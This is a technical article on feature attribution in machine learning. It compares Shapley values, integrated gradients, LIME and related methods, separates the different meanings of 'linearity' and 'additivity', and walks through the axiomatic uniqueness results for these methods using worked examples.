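# Linearity in feature attribution, and the methods that give it up

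## Feature attribution, coalition games and integrated gradients

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output for one input by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table of patients) a score for how much it contributed. Scores can be negative. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that diagnoses flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who sees that list can decide whether to believe the model.

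The same kind of list helps developers catch models that make correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. According to *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026), scores based on the Shapley value are now the default way to explain a model's predictions in economics. With both the Shapley value and integrated gradients, another popular method, each feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the individual models. Researchers have begun to question this property.

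### The baseline

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to the way people blame a cause for an outcome, by imagining the outcome without it. A trained network needs a full set of numbers as its input, so a user can't leave a feature out and must instead pick a baseline, a reference input or distribution of inputs that stands for the feature being absent. For images this could be an all-black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word). The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random draws from the training set.

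Given a baseline $x'$, most methods are designed to satisfy completeness, also called efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input $x$ and at the baseline.

A baseline can be chosen to keep certain features out of an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an applicant whom a loan model has turned down. If the baseline includes the applicant's own age, age scores zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change, such as by getting a high school diploma.

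### A small example

Two features are enough to show how the methods work. Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$$

with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a complete method has 4 units to hand out. Two of them plainly come from $x_1$ and one from $x_2$. The last unit comes from the product $x_1x_2$, an interaction: it appears only when both features are at 1, and neither has an obvious claim to it. Without the product there would be little to argue about. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, showed that several of the main methods give identical scores when the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

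The score that takes the least compute is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, which practitioners often multiply by the feature's value. Here the scores are 3 and 2, which total 5 because each feature gets full credit for the interaction. Gradients can also miss a contribution entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the score is also zero, although the feature has produced the whole output.

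Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which switches off random subsets of features, records the model's outputs and fits a linear surrogate to them, giving more weight to samples near the input. The surrogate's coefficients are the scores. In the example, a least-squares fit with a constant term and equal weight on all four on/off combinations gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5. Concentrating the weight more tightly around the input moves the scores towards the gradient's 3 and 2.

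### Turning a model into a game

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players should divide what they earn together. A game is a payoff function $v(S)$ that assigns a number to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. In feature attribution, the players are the features. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work with other kinds of players. In some of it, the players are training examples, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$ alone. In other work, they are parts of a text given to a language model, and $v(S)$ is the probability that the model generates a certain statement from the parts in $S$.

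A model takes numbers and a game takes subsets, so something has to connect them. With a single baseline point this is easy. The features in $S$ keep their values from the input, the others take their baseline values, and the payoff is whatever the model outputs:

| Features in $S$ | What goes into the model | Payoff $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |
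| both | (1, 1) | 4 |

When the baseline is a distribution, the features outside $S$ vary, and the payoff has to boil many outputs down to one number. Taking their average gives the prediction game:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ are the fixed values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the random values of all the other features. The table is the special case where the distribution puts all its probability on one point. The name "prediction game" appears in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), where the model predicts how much reward an agent will collect. SHAP, the method from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) that popularised Shapley values in machine learning, also uses this game.

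How the other features vary matters a good deal. Lundberg and Lee define the average conditionally, over the values that the other features tend to take given the fixed ones, and then suggest assuming that features are independent as a simplification. If the features are independent, the conditional average and the simplified one agree. If they aren't, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case with the model $y^2$, which ignores a second feature $x$. In their data one very rare row has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, while every other row has $x = 1$ and a $y$ of 1 or 2, so fixing $x$ at 5 also fixes $y$ at 5. For the rare row, the conditional version gives each feature a credit of 11.25.

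The payoff need not be an average at all. In the variance game it is the variance of the output when the features in $S$ are at their fixed values and the others vary:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) uses this payoff, with variation coming from small random perturbations around the input. The payoff is the full variance when $S$ is empty and zero when $S$ contains every feature. A single baseline point would not work here, because every payoff would be zero. Suppose that each feature in the example is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance is then 2.1875 with neither feature fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed at 1, 2.25 with $x_2$ fixed at 1, and 0 with both fixed. Fixing a feature can therefore raise the variance, as fixing $x_2$ alone does here. Delbianco and Tohmé reverse this game by letting the features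 in $S$ vary and keeping the rest at the baseline, so the payoff starts at zero and ends at the full variance.

Different payoffs give different scores, and *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that each set of scores answers a different question. The prediction game explains why the output is 4 rather than its average value, while the variance game identifies which features, once known, reduce the output's variance.

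### The Shapley value

Given any game, imagine the features joining one at a time in a random order. Each arrival changes the payoff by some amount, that feature's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average of a feature's marginal contributions over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ features,

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

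The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$. In any one order, the changes in payoff add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so their averages over all orders do too, which makes the method complete.

In the example, the features can be added in only two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 2 and $x_2$ then adds another 2. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 3. On average, $x_1$ gets 2.5 and $x_2$ gets 1.5. The one unit from the interaction goes to whichever feature is added second, so each feature gets half of it on average.

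This equal split holds for every game. Any game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ has a unique breakdown into one term $d(T)$ for each nonempty group $T$ of features, such that $v(S)$ is the sum of the terms for all the groups inside $S$. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends. In the example they are 2 for $x_1$ alone, 1 for $x_2$ alone and 1 for the pair. Delbianco and Tohmé restate a known formula for the Shapley value in these terms:

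$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The features in an interaction share it equally, so each gets half of a two-way interaction and a third of a three-way one.

Exact computation becomes impractical with many features because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Ancona and colleagues put the limit at roughly 20 to 25 features. Beyond that, one can average over a sample of feature orders.

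### Integrated gradients

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that could cope with that. They also worried that switching features on one by one creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as photographs with scattered black pixels. Their alternative, integrated gradients, moves all the features together along the straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates each feature's slope on the way:

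$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because the integral covers the whole line between them, a feature can still receive a nonzero score when the function is flat near the input. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to approximate the integral. The method requires a model with usable gradients, so it can't be applied to ensembles of decision trees.

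On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $\alpha$. The slope is $2 + \alpha$ in $x_1$ and $1 + \alpha$ in $x_2$, so the averages over the line are 2.5 and 1.5. These equal the Shapley values, with the interaction again split equally between the two features.

The two methods don't always agree. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that, for smooth functions, the two methods match at every input and baseline exactly when the model is a sum of one-feature functions and products in which each feature appears at most once. The example has that form, but the cube of a sum, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, doesn't. For this function, with the input (5, 1) and a zero baseline, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate Shapley values of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients give 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. The gap is wider for the smaller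 of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the feature that limits it, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

Both methods depend just as heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the bare product $x_1x_2$, and the running example behaves the same way. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), $x_1$ has the same value in the baseline and the input, so both methods give 0 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. This reverses the ranking, although the model and the input have not changed.

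### Should the scores be a linear function of the model?

The running example is the sum of two models, $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. With the zero baseline, both methods give the first model scores of 2 and 1 and the second model scores of 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the scores for each input gives 2.5 and 1.5, which are the scores for the whole model. Scores add this way for any two models, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. This property is linearity in the model, one of several meanings of "linear" in this literature.

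Sundararajan and colleagues wanted linearity because an attribution ought to preserve any linear structure in the network. Linearity is also convenient. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so with a linear method one can explain each tree separately and average the explanations.

But convenience is a weak reason to require that every explanation's scores be a linear function of the model, and Li and colleagues write that the necessity of linearity "remains unclear". The variance game already violates it, since doubling a model's output quadruples the variance. Requiring linearity sharply narrows the choice of method, and a user who drops the requirement needs some other reason to trust one set of scores over another.

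## Four things "linear" can mean

Papers on feature attribution use "linear", and its near-synonym "additive", for four properties. The words can describe how scores respond to changes in the model, how a method treats a model without interactions, whether the scores sum to the right total, or the form of the explanation. A method can have one of these properties and lack the others, so an argument about "linearity" may apply to only one of them.

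### Linearity in the model

Write $\phi_i(f)$ for the score that a method gives feature $i$ when it explains the model $f$ at a fixed input and baseline. The method is linear in the model if, for all models $f$ and $g$ and all numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, adopt it unchanged. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, reject several other common axioms as too restrictive but keep this one as "a reasonable property for any attribution method to satisfy".

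Integrated gradients are linear in the model because the gradient of $af + bg$ is $a$ times the gradient of $f$ plus $b$ times the gradient of $g$, and integration preserves such sums. The Shapley value needs an extra step because its formula takes a game, not a model. The classical Shapley axiom is linearity in the game: the scores for $av + bw$ must be $a$ times the scores for $v$ plus $b$ times those for $w$. Sarpong and Commey list linearity in the game and linearity in the model as separate axioms. Linearity in the game always holds, because the formula only adds and subtracts payoffs with fixed weights. Linearity in the model follows if the game is a linear function of the model. The prediction game is, since its payoffs are averages of the model's output. The variance game isn't, so its Shapley values are linear in the game but not in the model.

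A method can also lose linearity by adapting to the model. Guided integrated gradients replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with one that depends on the model's gradients. It isn't linear in general, because $f$, $g$ and $f + g$ may each get a different path, and the scores for $f + g$ need not equal the sum of the scores for $f$ and $g$. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless mark it as linear in their table of methods and axioms.

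### Separability

Suppose that a model has no interactions, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. A method is separable if each feature then gets the score it would get from its own function alone:

$$\phi_j(f) = \phi_j(f_j)$$

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues call this property "linear". Gajewski and colleagues do the same, but also require the features to vary independently.

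Linearity in the model, together with the dummy axiom, implies separability. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that the model ignores. Linearity makes the scores for $f$ the sum of the scores for $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on, and the dummy axiom leaves feature $j$ with only its score from $f_j$.

The implication fails without the dummy axiom. In one of the methods that Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive, a feature's score is the average of the model over all values of the other features. For two features between 0 and 1, the score of $x_1$ is $\int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy$. This score is linear in $f$, but when the model is $x_2$, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5 even though the model doesn't use it. The conditional version of the Shapley value is also linear in the model, yet it can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. When Bilodeau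 and colleagues prove that Shapley values are separable, they use the simpler version, in which the other features are drawn independently of the fixed ones.

Separability doesn't imply linearity in the model either, and variance-based scores show why. If the features vary independently and the model has no interactions, the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the $f_j(X_j)$. Fixing feature $j$ removes $\mathrm{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$, whichever other features are already fixed. Every marginal contribution is the same, so their average is too. Counting a reduction in variance as positive, the Shapley value is

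$$\phi_j(f) = \mathrm{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$$

which depends on $f_j$ alone. For a linear model with coefficients $w_j$, this is $w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$. Gajewski and colleagues give this positive score in their proof, although their main formula has the opposite sign.

Because of the square, the score is not linear in the model. If $X_1$ has a variance of 1, then $x_1$ has a score of 1 in both $f = x_1$ and $g = -x_1$. Their sum is zero for every input, so $x_1$ has a score of 0 in $f + g$, but linearity would require a score of 2.

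The running example, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, behaves similarly when each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The scores are 1 and 0.25 for $2x_1 + x_2$, and about 0.09 each for $x_1x_2$. These add up to 1.09 and 0.34, but the scores for the whole model are 1.72 and 0.47. The whole model's scores are higher because the two parts tend to be high at the same time, and this covariance is included only when they are explained together.

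Even separability depends on independence here. Suppose the model is $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5. If fixing one feature leaves the distribution of the other unchanged, $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get alone.

### Completeness and the additive format

Completeness requires each model's scores to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. When the baseline is a distribution, the average output replaces $f(x')$. Completeness does not constrain how the scores for different models relate.

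The gradient is linear in the model and separable, but it isn't complete. In the running example, its scores total 5, while the output rises by 4.

Integrated gradients are complete only if the model is smooth enough. Being differentiable almost everywhere is not enough in general, as later work cited by Bilodeau and colleagues shows, although Sundararajan and colleagues stated that it was. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The line between these points runs along the kink where $x_1 = x_2$, so the slopes are undefined at every point on it and there are no scores to add up.

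The egalitarian least core, a method from cooperative game theory, is complete but not linear in the model. Among all complete sets of scores, it keeps those that make the largest shortfall of any coalition's scores below its payoff as small as possible, and then picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Consider

$$f = x_1\max(x_2, x_3)$$

with the input (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline. The payoff is 1 for any coalition that contains $x_1$ and at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ can earn the whole payoff together, a shortfall of zero leaves nothing for $x_3$. By the same reasoning it leaves nothing for $x_2$, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0.

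Linearity would require scores of −1, 0 and 0 for the model $-f$. In that game $x_1$ alone has a payoff of 0, and so do $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, but the scores must total −1. The best compromise leaves $x_1$ and the pair each 0.5 short of their payoff, which gives scores of −0.5, −0.25 and −0.25.

It is easy to confuse completeness with the definition of "additive feature attribution" that Lundberg and Lee introduced. They call a method additive if its explanation has the form

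$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Any list of scores, together with any constant, produces a function of this form, so the format alone rules out very little. Lundberg and Lee write that the sum approximates the model's output. They treat an exact match at the input as a separate property, local accuracy. If $\phi_0$ is the baseline output, local accuracy is the same as completeness.

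LIME fits the format but is not complete. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with a zero baseline and an input of (1, 1, 1), a least-squares fit with a constant and equal weight on all eight on/off combinations gives each feature 0.25. These attributions sum to 0.75, but the output rises by 1.

### Linearity in the input

The function $g(z)$ is linear in $z$, the on/off pattern of the features, while other surrogates are linear in the feature values. In both cases the scores are the slopes of a simple function that approximates the model at the input being explained and at other inputs. Completeness, by contrast, concerns only two points, the input and the baseline.

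In the running example, the equal-weight fit that gave scores of 2.5 and 1.5 has a constant of −0.25:

| Features present | Model | Equal-weight fit | Constant set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| both | 4 | 3.75 | 4 |

The equal-weight scores sum to 4, as completeness requires, but the surrogate is off by 0.25 at every combination. With the same scores and the constant set to zero, the surrogate matches the model exactly at the input and the baseline but is off by 0.5 at the combinations in between. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values always result from a least-squares fit of this second kind, with weights that force a match at those two points.

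A surrogate that is linear in the input needn't be linear in the model. LIME is both if the sampling distribution is fixed in advance. Bilodeau and colleagues write it as a least-squares problem with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients, whose solution is

$$\beta = \big(\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[z f(z)]$$

Here $z$ is a random input near the one being explained. The model appears only in the last factor, so doubling $f$ doubles the scores, and adding two models adds their scores. This no longer holds if LIME first uses the outputs to select a few features, because it may select different ones for $f$, $g$ and $f + g$.

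Separability also requires that the samples vary the features independently and that the fit include an unpenalised constant term. The formula above has no constant term, so it would give each feature a score of 0.32 for a model that always outputs 1, at the input (1, 1) and with the settings from Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments (Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$).

### Additive games

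The four properties above describe methods or their explanations. Additivity of a game describes what a method has to explain. A game is additive if

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$$

The running example isn't additive, because the features have values of 2 and 1 alone but 4 together. It would be additive without the product term. A model with no interactions produces an additive prediction game if the other features are sampled independently of the fixed ones. If the features themselves are independent, it also produces an additive variance game. In an additive game, each feature contributes the same amount no matter when it joins, so Shapley values are separable in both cases.

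An additive game doesn't show that the model has no interactions. Consider

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$$

with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1). The last term vanishes whenever each feature is 0 or 1, so the payoffs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and both Shapley values are 1. Integrated gradients pass through the points in between, where the interaction is active, and give 5/6 and 7/6.

### Methods and properties compared

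In the second table, the entries for Shapley values and the egalitarian least core are for the prediction game, with the other features varying independently of the fixed ones. The last column shows whether the scores are the slopes of a linear approximation to the model's output.

| Method | Linear in the model | Separable | Complete | Linear in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Yes: payoffs are averages of the output | Yes: without interactions the game is additive | Yes: the contributions in every order sum to the total | Yes: a weighted least-squares fit gives the same scores |
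| Integrated gradients | Yes: gradients and integrals preserve sums | Yes: the slope in $x_j$ depends only on $f_j$ | Yes, if the model is smooth enough on the line | No: the method averages slopes and fits no surrogate |
| Gradient | Yes: differentiation preserves sums | Yes: the slope in $x_j$ depends only on $f_j$ | No: the baseline plays no part | Yes: the scores are the slopes of the tangent plane |
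| LIME, fixed sampling distribution | Yes, unless it selects features using the outputs | Only with independent samples and an unpenalised constant | Not in general: the fit can miss the input and the baseline | Yes: the surrogate is linear by design |
| Variance-based Shapley values | No: doubling the model quadruples the scores | Yes, if the features vary independently | No: the scores sum to the output's variance | No: the scores describe the spread of the output |
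| Egalitarian least core | No: $f$ and $-f$ can get scores that aren't opposites | Yes: in an additive game only one set of scores avoids a shortfall | Yes: it considers only complete scores | No: it limits shortfalls but not overshoots |

### The same word in different papers

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods which are complete and "linear" can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks. By "linear" they mean separable, so the theorem also applies to the egalitarian least core, even though that method isn't linear in the model.

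The word "linearity" could mislead users of VARSHAP. Gajewski and colleagues list efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property (the dummy axiom for games) as the Shapley axioms their method satisfies, then add "linearity", by which they mean separability. Someone who took this to mean linearity in the model might explain a random forest by averaging the scores of its trees. That is wrong for variance-based scores, because the average leaves out the covariances between trees and scales the variances incorrectly.

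"Additive" is no more precise than "linear". Game theorists use "additivity" for the rule that the scores for $v + w$ are the sums of the scores for $v$ and $w$. Sarpong and Commey call methods additive if they aim for completeness. The software paper *midr* (2025) describes additive methods as breaking a prediction down into a baseline and contributions, which sounds like completeness. But it also counts LIME as additive when LIME's surrogate is linear in on/off features. That matches Lundberg and Lee's format, which doesn't require the parts to sum to the prediction.

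## How linearity singles out one attribution method

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that four axioms leave only one way to score the players in a game. For games with $v(\emptyset) = 0$, with features as the players, the axioms are:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
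- Null player: a feature that never changes the payoff gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: the scores for $v + w$ are the sums of the scores for $v$ and $w$.

The first three apply to one game at a time. Only additivity connects the scores for different games.

### Shapley's proof

In the unanimity game $u_T$, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every feature in the group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are the Harsanyi dividends $d(T)$. To find them, start with single features, where $d(\{i\}) = v(\{i\})$, and work up to larger groups:

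$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

In the running example, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the pair's dividend is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so $v = 2u_1 + u_2 + u_{12}$.

Now take a single piece, $c\,u_T$. Features outside $T$ never change the payoff, so they score zero. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they score the same, and by efficiency each gets $c/|T|$. Additivity then gives the scores for the whole game:

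| Game | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Axioms used |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2u_1$ | 2 | 0 | null player, efficiency |
| $u_2$ | 0 | 1 | null player, efficiency |
| $u_{12}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | symmetry, efficiency |
| $v$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | additivity |

Without additivity, we couldn't use the first three rows to work out the last. Neither feature is null in $v$, and they aren't interchangeable because they have different values on their own. Only efficiency applies, and it only requires the two scores to sum to 4. The egalitarian least core satisfies the first three axioms for every game, but its scores for $x_1\max(x_2, x_3)$ are 1, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

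The proof does not use the other half of linearity, that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. The first three axioms already determine the scores of $c\,u_T$ for every $c$, including negative ones.

Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms fix the scores for a game even if they hold only for the games one can build by adding and subtracting its subgames (the same game with some players left out). Someone who wants to explain one model therefore doesn't need to assume additivity for all games. In the running example, the subgames with one feature are $2u_1$ and $u_2$, and subtracting both from $v$ leaves $u_{12}$, so every piece in the table comes from the model being explained.

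### Young's theorem

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young proved the same result without additivity or the null-player axiom. He replaced them with strong monotonicity: if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $w$ as in game $v$, its score in $w$ must be at least as large too. If the contributions are equal, the rule applies in both directions, so the scores must be equal. This weaker condition is called marginality. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) proves the result using only efficiency, symmetry and marginality.

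In the running example, we can find the Shapley values without adding the scores of two games. The first feature, $x_1$, contributes 2 alone and 3 after $x_2$. It makes the same contributions in the model $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, where the two features are interchangeable and the output is 5, so each gets 2.5. By marginality, $x_1$ also gets 2.5 in the original model. Similarly, $x_2$ makes the same contributions in $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ as in the original. The features are interchangeable there too and the output is 3, so $x_2$ gets 1.5 in both models.

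With more features, the proof makes them interchangeable one at a time. Pintér's example has three players and the payoffs in the first column below. The aim is to find the second player's score in $v$.

| Coalition | $v$ | $w$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Player 2 makes the same contributions in $w$ as in $v$, but in $w$ players 1 and 2 are interchangeable. Player 3 makes the same contributions in $z$ as in $w$, and in $z$ all three players are interchangeable, so each scores 1. Player 3 therefore also scores 1 in $w$, which leaves 3 for the other two, or 1.5 each. Player 2 must then score 1.5 in $v$ as well, because its contributions there are the same as in $w$.

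Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality, and its formula is linear in the game, so linearity follows from these three axioms. Anyone who rejects linearity must also reject at least one of them. The egalitarian least core fails marginality. It gives $x_2$ a score of 0 in $x_1\max(x_2, x_3)$ but 0.25 in $x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$, although $x_2$ makes the same marginal contributions in both.

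Symmetry can't be dropped as well. Lundberg and Lee argued in the SHAP paper that it was redundant in Young's theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. The model $x_1x_2x_3$ shows why symmetry is needed when every feature is 1 in the input and almost always 0 in the data. If the features are added in the fixed order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and each is scored by its marginal contribution, $x_3$ gets almost the whole output of 1 and the others get almost nothing. The Shapley values are about a third each, but the fixed-order scores also satisfy all of the axioms that Lundberg and Lee kept.

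They are also linear in the model, as is any weighted average over orders with weights fixed in advance. In the running example, one order gives scores of 2 and 2, and the other gives 3 and 1. Linearity, efficiency and the null-player axiom allow any weighted average of the two, and symmetry is the reason to weight them equally.

### Characterising integrated gradients

Sundararajan and Najmi note that when features can change gradually instead of switching on all at once, infinitely many methods satisfy versions of Shapley's four axioms. Many are path methods, which follow a path from the baseline to the input and add up the changes in the model's output due to each feature. Integrated gradients is one example. Shapley values average the results over all paths that switch one feature at a time.

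Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance (networks that compute the same function get the same scores). They relied on a 2004 theorem about cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman, which assumes that more demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks need not meet these conditions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the claim is false if paths may not double back, as in Friedman's theorem. The same mistake undermined a later uniqueness claim by Sundararajan and Najmi.

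A path that doubles back can satisfy all four axioms and still give strange scores. For the model $x_1x_2$, let the path go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The top edge, where $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0, subtracts 1 from the score of $x_1$. Each of the two trips up the right edge adds 1 to the score of $x_2$. So $x_1$ scores −1 and $x_2$ scores 2, although raising $x_1$ never lowers the output on this square.

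The repair by Lundstrom and colleagues adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are exactly the averages over paths that never double back.

Linearity extends Friedman's theorem from non-decreasing models to models that rise and fall. A smooth model has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing, and the theorem then applies to the sum. Completeness and the dummy axiom fix the scores of each term in the linear function. By linearity, subtracting these from the scores of the sum gives the scores of the original model.

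Shapley values satisfy all of this too, so singling out integrated gradients takes still more axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove several versions:

| Starting point | Axioms | Where linearity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Methods with a single path that never doubles back | symmetry, affine scale invariance | every path method is linear |
| All methods | linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | an axiom |
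| All methods | linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | an axiom |
| All methods, for models that equal their own power series | a rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | missing from the theorem's wording, but needed |

Affine scale invariance means that a temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Proportionality means that if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the inputs. For example, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) gets scores of 180 and 36.

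Symmetric monotonicity resembles Young's axiom but uses slopes instead of marginal contributions. If one model's slope in $x_i$ never exceeds another model's slope in $x_j$ between the baseline and the input, the score of $x_i$ per unit of change can't exceed that of $x_j$. Linearity is still one of the required axioms here, whereas Young didn't need it. For networks with kinks, non-decreasing positivity or a modified form of the monotonicity axiom is also required.

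The last version starts from products such as $x_1^{100}x_2$. Shapley values give each feature half of the output, while integrated gradients give $x_1$ 100/101 of it, in proportion to the powers. A rule for single products doesn't determine the scores of a sum of products, so this version needs linearity, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include in their summary table.

### Attribution between layers

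Linearity has a more specific justification inside a neural network, where researchers want to know how much each activation (a number computed in one layer) contributes to each activation in the next layer. A layer's activations form a vector, and the individual units are only one possible set of axes for it. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) look for axes that produce few interactions between layers, and measure those interactions with integrated gradients. They work mostly at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, whose separate post *Interpretability* gives their reasons for using integrated gradients.

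When the target layer is given new axes, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, and a linear method gives it the same weighted sum of the old scores. Suppose two target units compute $2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, with scores of (2, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) for $x_1$ and $x_2$. A new coordinate equal to their sum gets (2.5, 1.5), and one equal to their difference gets (1.5, 0.5). Variance-based scores can't be combined in this way.

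Changing the axes in the source layer is a different problem, because it changes the features that receive the scores. The post therefore adds an axiom that if one axis points along the activation vector, that axis must get the full score and the others nothing. With a zero baseline, the straight line to the activation vector stays on that axis. For any other path that doesn't double back, the post constructs a function for which the path gives credit to a direction in which the activation vector has no component. It concludes that integrated gradients is the only method left. But the argument starts from Friedman's theorem and omits the positivity axiom, so it has the gap that Lundstrom and colleagues had already found.

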